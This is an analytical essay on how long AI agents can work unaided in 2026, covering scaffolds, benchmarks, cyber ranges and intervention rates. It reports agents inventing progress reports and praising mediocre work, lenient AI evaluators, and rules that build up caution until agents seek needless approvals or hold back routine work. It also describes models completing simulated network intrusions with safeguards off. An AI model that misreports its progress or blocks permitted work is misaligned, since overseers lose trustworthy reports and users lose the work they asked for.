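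Khanal and colleagues take this as strong evidence against "naive episodic memory", meaning a simple record of past events added to the agent's context. It is weaker evidence about memory in general, for two reasons. First, the study tested open-source models available by April 2026, months before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the best open models trail the leading closed ones. Second, other forms of memory may work differently. A scaffold that keeps inserting old events into the context can distract a model, while a notes file takes up little of the context until the model opens it.

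Even if one model can work without a memory aid, its successors may still need one. In very long sessions, Fable 5 sometimes suggested starting a new session or cut its work short, much as Sonnet 4.5 had done. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* traces this mostly to scaffolds that show the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown or adding a line telling the model it has plenty of context left.

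### Tool handling

SWE-agent's special editor accounted for much of its advantage in 2024. Its developers later wrote mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines of Python that gives the model only the ordinary command line. With the best models of late 2025, mini-SWE-agent solved about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, roughly six times the share that the original SWE-agent solved on the full benchmark. The two sets of problems differ, so this comparison measures progress only roughly, but a high score no longer requires a special editor.

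METR's comparison of scaffolds supports the same conclusion, since Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's default scaffolds. Both findings concern self-contained technical tasks that a program can score, so they may not apply to jobs that involve several applications.

Training has replaced some of the help models used to need with tools. For example, Anthropic trained Fable 5 to use the command line and cropping tools on images that are blurred or upside down. Claude Code's prompt used to include examples of tool use, but these led the newest models to try a narrower range of things. Good tool design can make such examples unnecessary. The to-do list, for instance, accepts only "pending", "in progress" and "completed" as the status of a task, which suggests how to use it.

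Automatic reminders cover some of the remaining weaknesses. In coding loops, Fable 5.1 sometimes requests files one at a time when it could request them together. Anthropic suggests that the scaffold add a sentence after each set of tool results, prompting the model to list what it needs and request all the independent items at once. The programming interface hides the older copies, so the model reads only the latest one. A person watching the run might not know about these reminders.

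### Error recovery

Agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The evaluator in Anthropic's scaffold was meant to correct this, but at first it was also too lenient. It found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgments became reasonable.

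Later models check their work more readily. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic advises dropping verification instructions written for earlier models. Those instructions helped when models checked too little, but Claude Opus 5 checks its work by default, and the instructions make it check too much.

An independent check still tends to work better than a model's review of its own work, so Anthropic's Fable 5 guide recommends separate verifier agents that start with a fresh context. The guide also suggests telling the model to compare every claim of progress with a tool result. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Fable 5 could therefore still make up progress without the instruction, as the ARC Evals agents did in 2023.

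Khanal and colleagues even found that the strongest models in their study had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs. Their detector looks at the last five tool calls and calculates how varied they are:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of those calls that went to tool i. A sudden rise in H counts as a meltdown. This measure would miss an agent stuck calling one tool, because that tool's share is 1 and H is zero. It could also flag an agent that is trying several tools after sensibly changing its approach. The researchers tuned the threshold on runs that people had labelled. They attribute the high rate to more ambitious strategies. It is therefore doubtful that the strongest models broke down more often.

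Equipment failures are a separate problem, which products now help handle. In an early version of Managed Agents, the loop and the files shared one container (an isolated space on a server), and a run was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then separated them, so if a container fails now, the model receives an error message and can request a new one. If the loop crashes, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event. *Long-running Agents*, an article on Addy Osmani's website, argues that a working agent takes an evening and a short script to build, and that most of what Google and Anthropic sell for long runs makes it recoverable, secure and observable.

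### Deciding when the work is finished

Three successive Fable guides deal with agents that stop too soon. Fable 5 occasionally announced its next command and ended its turn without running it. Fable 5.1 sometimes did the same on complex jobs, or asked permission for a step the user had already requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still lists the problem, including stops at ordinary obstacles such as a timeout. Fable 5.2 stops early more often at low and medium "effort", the setting that controls how much the model thinks.

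Stopping to ask is useful when a person is working alongside the model and wants to approve each step, but it can leave an overnight run idle until morning. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5.1 that the user is not watching and can't answer questions. That one sentence provides much of the benefit of a longer set of instructions.

Claude Code can also enforce a stopping rule. According to Anthropic's usage advice, a user can set a goal, and a separate evaluator checks after every turn whether the agent has met it. A user can also supply a script, such as a test suite, that keeps the agent from ending its turn until the check passes. If the script blocks the agent eight times in a row, Claude Code lets the turn end anyway, so an impossible check can't trap the agent forever.

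These features affect how many human interventions are counted. A run in which a person types "continue" ten times has ten interventions, while a run in which a script sends the same ten messages has none, even though the model needed just as much prompting to finish.

### What changed in hand-written instructions

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for advanced models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Anthropic measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

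Some of that text was still needed. Anthropic moved the directions for code review and verification into separate files, called skills, that the model opens when it needs them, and moved directions for individual tools into the tools' own descriptions. Some of the original rules were there to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting a user's files, and the evaluations' average scores on coding tasks might not reveal a small increase in that risk.

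The table shows how some of the advice changed.

| Subject | Earlier instruction or practice | Later advice |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in code | Write none by default, and keep any to one short line | Match the surrounding code |
| Repetition | State tool instructions in more than one place | State them once, in the tool's description |
| Reference material | Put everything in the prompt at the start | Let the model open files when it needs them |
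| Progress reports | Hold all findings for the final answer | Remove that line, and ask for short updates if wanted |
| Plans | Store a simple written specification | Supply tests, working code or a detailed mock-up |

The first row illustrates why old rules became a burden. Earlier models often wrote incorrect comments, so a near-ban on comments was worthwhile even though some complicated code needed explaining. Newer models could judge when code needed a comment. By then, the rule also conflicted with other instructions, and the model had to work out which to follow.

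Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) describes how old rules accumulate because someone adds one after each mistake and nobody removes it when a better model arrives. Anthropic's Fable 5 guide warned that skills written for earlier models were often "too prescriptive" and could make the output worse.

By November, even recent instructions needed review. The Fable 5.2 guide has a section for people who carry over prompts, skills or scaffolds from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. The guide also covers caution that builds up in an agent's rules and notes until the agent asks for approvals it doesn't need or holds back routine work. The suggested remedies include deleting certain lines from prompts and agents' notes. Anthropic also advises users to retest the effort settings, because the same setting can produce a different amount of thinking in each model.

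Some prompt revisions reflect a change in the model's habits and have little to do with its ability. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompts that Anthropic uses in its chat product. The Fable 5 prompt included lengthy instructions discouraging lists and bold type. The Fable 5.1 prompt permits lists wherever they help, and according to Anthropic's guide, this model tends to use too little formatting. A shorter prompt can therefore mean only that a model that used to overdo something now does too little of it.

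Users still have to tell the model what it can't find out by looking. The Fable guides recommend explaining the purpose of the work, setting its scope and stating which actions need approval. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the company's norms. It still recommends numbered steps when the order matters. Omissions can do more harm in long runs than in short ones. The model has to guess whenever it reaches something the user left open, and larger jobs contain more such gaps, as Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out.

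### Evidence that scaffolds still matter

*Agent Harness Engineering*, also on Osmani's website, argues that a decent model in a great scaffold beats a great model in a bad one. Results on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine desktop applications with the command line, give this some support. The table shows how often two models completed a whole task in four different scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
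|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its own developer's scaffold and worst in the rival's. Opus 4.7 had three times as many successes in its best scaffold as in its worst. A likely reason is that developers train models with their own tools, which would mean that training has made the models more dependent on a familiar scaffold. METR could have missed this effect because it paired each model with its own developer's scaffold.

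Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), who collected these figures in *LongHorizon-Harness*, also built a scaffold around existing scaffolds. It separates three jobs that a single agent normally does in one growing context. A manager reads the goal and a record of the work so far, then writes a contract for one subtask, with conditions for success. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context. An auditor, which can view files and screens but not change them, checks what the executor actually did.

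The manager can't see the computer, so it relies on the auditor's reports and marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has found evidence. It then writes the next contract, declares the job finished, reports that it is blocked, or asks the user for something. The scaffold discards the executor's history after each round so that a false claim of success doesn't become a premise for later steps. The design is meant to keep models from repeating mistakes that remain in their context.

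Ma and colleagues compared this scaffold with Claude Code alone, using Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus in both. The scaffold raised the model's success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench (from 59 tasks to 92) and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The smaller gain on Terminal-Bench is consistent with the evidence from mini-SWE-agent and METR that elaborate scaffolds add less to command-line work.

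On OSWorld 2.0, which tests longer desktop jobs, the scaffold tripled Qwen's success rate from 2.8% to 8.3%, but that is only six more tasks out of 108. The stronger Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3% on a small subset, a gain of about five tasks. The scaffold thus helped a leading model too, but the sample is too small to show whether stronger models benefit less.

In Ma and colleagues' WeaveBench runs, the agents had full administrator rights on the test machine, while those in the table above had an ordinary user account, so the scores do not show that Qwen had overtaken Opus 4.7. The rise from 51.8% to 80.7% is a fair comparison because both runs had the same rights. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since repeated rounds of work and auditing give the model more chances to find and repair an error.

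The newest models' scores can also depend heavily on the set-up, meaning the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the benchmark's organizer, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

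The adapted set-up may have let the model work the way OpenAI had trained it to, as Codex seems to have done for GPT-5.5 on WeaveBench, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the set-up did part of the reasoning. But the gap does complicate comparisons between developers. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, ahead of the OpenAI model that got a perfect score on the adapted one.

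## 2026: what harder solved problems show about sustained work

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a mathematics index from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 164 on the institute's software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gaps are small, but they show that a model can lead on one kind of hard problem without leading on another.

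Solving a harder problem is evidence of longer sustained work only if the problem is harder because it takes more steps or because more of its steps depend on each other, and if the model takes those steps itself in one run. Many of the most impressive results of 2026 don't clearly meet these conditions.

### Four sources of difficulty

Some problems have short solutions but are hard because they need a rare insight. Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? People can try arrangements for hours. The answer is no, because opposite corners have the same colour. Removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one of each.

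Problems can also be hard because they require specialist knowledge. A professor might need a week of reading to tackle a problem that combines results from two distant branches of mathematics, while a model that learned both in training can start at once.

The remaining two sources are the number of steps and the dependence between them. The 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle that MAKER solved has many steps that depend on one another, but each step is easy, since anyone who knows the rule can choose and make the next move in a second or two.

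METR's horizons are based on human working time, which does not distinguish a problem that takes an expert a week of steady work from one that takes a week of waiting for the right idea.

### FrontierMath and the open problems

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, is hard mainly because its problems require insight and knowledge. The 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Tier 4 has another 50 problems, which are harder. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 finding that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

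This is enormous progress in mathematics, but it is weak evidence that models can work on their own for longer. An expert who spends three days on a problem may spend two of them finding the relevant theory, which the model may already have learned. The score also depends on the final answer, so a model that finds a shortcut gets the same credit as one that works through a long calculation.

FrontierMath: Open Problems contains questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The first one AI solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that they couldn't prove it then or in several later attempts. Brian had placed it in the "Moderately Interesting" category. In July 2026, David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a problem in the "Solid Result" category, about the 2-adic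 absolute Galois group.

These categories rank problems by how much a solution would matter to mathematicians, not by how many steps it takes. A one-page counterexample can disprove an important conjecture. How long a problem has been open isn't a reliable guide to the number of steps either, because some old problems are open only because few people ever worked on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement raised the question of how hard people had tried to solve the problems that AI was starting to solve.

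A finished proof gives a rough minimum for the length of the reasoning behind it, because a model that didn't already know the argument had to get at least those steps right. A token budget sets a maximum. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that, in its own tests, the institute runs each model four times per problem, with compaction and up to one million output tokens per attempt. That is around 750,000 words, so an attempt can be long, but it can't go on for weeks. Other people can also submit solutions, and Epoch's budget does not apply to them.

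A solution doesn't show how long it took to find, how many approaches failed, how many attempts ran in parallel or whether a person suggested the right direction. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, although anyone can check the multiplication by hand in a few minutes.

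*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) removed some of these unknowns by giving every model the same problems and budget. In August 2026, 652 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős were still open, and Bloom chose 68 of them for their interest and difficulty. A model must work without human help and has $300 per problem to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems.

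The same model scored 98% on Tier 4. The difference doesn't establish a limit on how long the model can work. Mathematicians and months of attempts with AI had already failed to solve any of the problems in the new set, so a low score was likely from the start. The scoring also gives zero both to a model that runs out of ideas and to one that has the right idea but loses track halfway through the proof.

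When translating a known proof into a form that a computer can check, mathematicians have already supplied the main insights, but the proof checker rejects any gap in a very long chain of dependent steps. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This is therefore more direct evidence of sustained work than a short proof of something new.

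### MirrorCode: rebuilding whole programs

Some benchmarks are now designed to make length the main source of difficulty. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation and run the original any number of times, so it can always find out what the program should do. The hard part is designing a structure for the whole program and making every piece work within it.

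The agent's version passes only if it produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about a third of them, so it can't pass by storing the right answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing one about an obscure command for dates, but the benchmark counts this as a failure because it requires every test to pass. An empty file would get the same score, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how much of a task an agent completed when it falls short of full success.

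The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. By that estimate, the newer models solved both more programs and larger ones.

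The 19-day run cost $2,600 and had no human intervention. By itself, it shows only that the scaffold and the model kept running. Epoch AI now allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt on its leaderboard. The leaderboard covers the 15 medium and large programs, each rebuilt in two languages, so its scores cannot be compared with the launch scores.

Models were probably trained on many of the original programs, because most are open source. Epoch screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. Memorization may still have helped, but it doesn't explain the results as a whole.

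### EdgeBench: twelve hours with feedback

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) has 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Experts' recorded effort averaged 57.2 hours per task, with a maximum of 320 hours. Most tasks have either no perfect answer or one that no current agent can reach, so an agent can keep improving its work for the full 12 hours it is allowed.

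The agent can get feedback by running its own tests at any time or by submitting its work to a separate judge, which scores it on hidden cases and returns the result. The software also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result. The table shows average scores out of 100, each based on the agent's best work up to that point.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Gain after the first 2 hours |
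|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

Each task has its own scale, and the first half of the points may be much easier to earn than the second, so a score of 51.3 does not mean that Opus 4.8 did half of 57 hours' work.

Progress within a run can be uneven. One GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours, but only 27 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Between the fourth and fifth hours, it identified its estimates of the source's speed and separation as the main weakness. That part of the score then rose from 64 to 89. By the end, the overall score had risen from 42.8 to 67.0.

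### CEO-Bench: 500 days of running a company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a simulated software company for 500 days. An agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, and its score is the cash left at the end. The run ends if the cash falls below zero.

The decisions depend on each other over long periods. The agent pays for research now and may get a better product weeks later. If it neglects customer support, customers leave and complain to others, which makes new customers harder to find. The agent has to infer how satisfied customers are from sales records and social media. Competitors and the economy also change during the run.

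Each model had three runs. The table shows a selection.

| Agent | Runs that ended in bankruptcy | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | None; lasted at most 59 days |
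| Fixed rules, without a language model | Not reported | $15.8 million |

A model could stay in business while managing it badly. Qwen 3.7 Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash survived every run but lost most of their money, while GPT-5.6 Sol made a fortune in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two. A model could also complete a run without managing the business for all 500 days. In its best run, Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of the simulation and held its cash for the rest of it.

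The fixed rules beat every model. They keep prices constant, concentrate on a few groups of customers and adjust capacity to recent use. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reported rules were the best of many versions tried, while the models had to learn the market during the run. But it shows that following a good strategy steadily for 500 days is easy once someone has found it. The models mainly struggled to find a good strategy and adapt it.

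The scaffold mattered here too. The researchers used a minimal one that cleared the agent's history every simulated week and kept only a memory file the agent could edit. Fable 5 took far fewer actions per day and earned less in Claude Code than in the minimal scaffold, as did GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark with shorter jobs, has scores for late-2026 models. Of its 122 public tasks from professional work, Gemini 4 Carbon completes 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. Gemini's total run time averages about 77 minutes per task. With partial credit, its average score is 77.4%. If a completed task counts as 100%, Gemini must have averaged about 58% on the tasks it failed.

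Partial success may not be much use to an employer. Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Repeated attacks on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether agents can break into simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. Each step of an attack gives the agent the access it needs for the next. The ranges stay the same, so AISI can run a model many times and compare it with its successors.

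AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed Cooling Tower.

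If all 32 steps were equally hard and every error were fatal, success in 3 of 10 runs would correspond to 96.3% reliability per step, and 6 of 10 to 98.4%. Ten runs are too few to be sure that the later Mythos was better on this range. The budget of 100 million tokens per attempt also limited the results, since success was still rising with computation when the agents reached it.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The agent has to find a workable chain of steps as well as complete it.

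GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. Even that would be a very large change from a model that never succeeded, and the repeated successes rule out a single lucky attempt as the explanation.

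The newer model also took less time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Measuring sustained work by run time would therefore make GPT-6.2 Astra look like the weaker model.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A setup mistake gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended, so they may have skipped part of the chain. Nobody was defending the network. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. The safeguards affect what the public can do with the models, but the extra access matters more for judging sustained work because it makes the true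 length of the chain uncertain.

### Separating persistence from skill

An agent can fail a long task because it lacks a skill that one step requires, or because it does worse as the run goes on. A final score combines these two causes, while a curve of partial progress over time partly separates them.

In EdgeBench, the differences between models appeared early. Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.1 by 13.0 points after two hours and by 13.9 after twelve. GLM-5.1 improved almost as much as Opus 4.8 over the next ten hours, although it had more easy points left to gain. Most of Opus 4.8's advantage therefore seems to come from skill it already showed in the first two hours.

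The average scores follow an S-shaped curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has worked, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half that score, and β sets how steeply it rises. ByteDance Seed explains the shape by proposing that each solved part of a task helps the agent solve related parts. On this account, progress is slow at first because little has been solved, and slows again at the end because little remains. This is plausible, but three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the fit alone doesn't confirm it. The curve describes averages over many tasks, while single runs stall and jump. The researchers expect the curve to fail on tasks with strong bottlenecks, which are common in long chains of dependent steps.

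A rising curve can also result from luck, since an agent that keeps guessing will occasionally beat its best score. To rule this out, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, once as a continuous run and once as six separate two-hour runs that each started from nothing. It averaged 43.0 in the continuous run, while its best attempts in the two-hour runs averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is fairly direct evidence of sustained work, because the model and the total time were the same. Part of the difference must come from keeping half-finished work, as people also do to complete long jobs.

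A larger context window helped Opus 4.8, but the advantage shrank over time. On 42 tasks, the model scored 5.8 points higher with a window of one million tokens than with 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher by the twelfth hour. If forgetting were the main obstacle in long runs, the advantage should have grown.

The researchers measured how much each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and a line through the leading models gives a doubling time of roughly three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved the score, so their larger gains didn't come only from submitting more often. The similar starting points reduce the influence of prior knowledge, but two hours is a short test of persistence, and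 a model that is better at each step would also gain faster.

Another approach is to compare short and long versions of the same task. When Chen, Narasimhan and Liu cut CEO-Bench to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more than its starting cash. Weak long-term planning therefore can't be the only reason models struggle to run the company. But the two versions differ in more than length, because a new company may need more than 50 days to earn back what it spends on finding customers. HORIZON changes less at once by inserting extra required steps into a task.

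The most informative measure is success by depth, meaning how often agents complete each step once they have reached it. For step k, this is:

q_k = runs that complete step k / runs that complete step k − 1

An agent's chance of finishing a 32-step range is the product of its chances of completing each step once it gets there. AISI reports the average number of steps completed, which is useful but can hide why an agent fails. Suppose two agents both average 16 steps. One finishes the whole range in half its runs and fails at the first step in the rest, while the other always gets stuck at step 17. The first is unreliable at the start and the second lacks a particular skill, but neither becomes less capable as the run gets longer.

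If q_k falls with depth, the later steps may only be harder. An evaluator could test this by starting fresh agents at step 20, with all the access and information that the earlier steps provide, and comparing them with agents that reached step 20 by themselves. If the fresh agents did better, the long history would be causing some of the failures. The setup error in Zero Energy gave agents a head start, and repeating the test without the error would show how much of the chain it had removed.

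## 2026: how often people still step in during real work

When an agent goes wrong at work, somebody can usually step in, and a timely message may save hours of work, whereas a benchmark allows no such help. The number of interventions in ordinary use is therefore another measure of autonomy, one that isn't limited to the tasks that benchmark designers could build and score. However, it also depends on who is supervising, since a nervous person would interrupt the same agent more often than a patient one.

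### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how the company's research staff had used coding agents since January. Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but they still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistook this estimate for the time the agents spent.

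An AI agent grouped the tasks by estimated human time and judged whether each had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its graph of success rates leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Leaving out the uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are. Running a repaired script shows whether it works, but it may take months to learn whether a proposed experiment was a good idea. The remaining tasks are likely to be the ones that are easy to check, which are also the ones agents do best.

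In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human direction, so a system can meet it and still need corrections in most of its longer jobs.

In November OpenAI reported a different quantity, the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention. The table shows its estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

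| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A simple formula connects the two kinds of figure. Let S be the share of tasks that succeed with or without help, and I the share of those successes that involved an intervention. The share that succeed unaided is:

U = S × (1 − I)

For the longer tasks in October, U was 35%. S was therefore 70% if half of the successes still involved an intervention, and 50% if 30% of them did. We can't simply put September's figure for I into the formula, because OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison. S matters most to someone who can check on an agent from time to time, and U to someone who wants to leave it running overnight.

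OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. That could matter a great deal, because success varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers had delegated only these two kinds of work, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 60% would have raised overall success from 36% to 57% without any agent getting better. That increase is nearly as large as the one OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours.

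The change in tasks may also have made it harder for the agents to succeed. In September OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level work and longer tasks, and some of that work may be harder than its estimated hours suggest. Unaided success doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other. Better delegation probably doesn't explain all of that increase, because newer models also improved so much on AISI's networks, which hadn't changed. But the models' share of the increase can't be determined from these figures. OpenAI could measure it by giving October's agents a sample of March's requests.

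### Less need for help, or less watching

People also step in less often when they stop watching. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October the daily average was 5.7 agent workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only supervising could spend about ten minutes on each hour of agent activity.

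More than two-thirds of the researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. An agent may go uninterrupted because its work is good or because the researcher is busy reading another agent's output. If the researcher discovers a mistake the next morning and starts a new session to fix it, the first session contains no intervention and counts as a failure only if the classifier detects the mistake.

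The time an agent works between two messages from a person is just as ambiguous. If an agent used to stop after five minutes and now works for forty, the model may have become more capable. Alternatively, the user may have turned off permission requests after weeks in which every command was harmless, or the product may now send the reminder to continue that the user once typed. The turns could also be longer simply because the model is slower.

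Interruptions can increase even as an agent needs less help. A user who approves each command can correct the agent by refusing one. If that user later lets the agent run without approval, interrupting becomes the main way to correct it.

People have become more willing to hand over large jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* follows individual Codex users from December 2025 to May 2026. By the end, 80.6% had made at least one request that would take a person more than half an hour, and 70.2% had made one that would take more than an hour. The share who had asked for more than eight hours' work grew fastest, from a low base. OpenAI links the shift to Codex's improved ability to work independently, which is plausible. But these percentages include anyone who made a single large enough request, whether or not Codex finished the job.

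Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index weights tasks by human working time, so longer tasks count more. The 26% figure is a weak indication of how often people stepped in, because a task could count even if a person corrected Claude several times. Claude also produced some of the ratings. Lenient ratings could inflate the figure, but they could explain most of the increase only if they had become much more lenient since February.

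In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline (a chain of programs that process data), repaired it and tested the repair. It then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer's answer counts as an intervention, but Claude wasn't stuck. Because a bad deployment can do damage, a company might want a person to approve deployments however good the model becomes. Corrections and approvals should therefore be counted separately, because only a need for corrections is evidence of a limit on ability.

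### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI graded finished work by the standards it applies to its own staff. The project grew out of a February attempt by Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, to automate his job. The models failed all of his tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

The larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports, collects tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, in five categories. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) mentions graphic design and planning research projects among them. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from a person's work, and the score is the share of those items that the model's output satisfies. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

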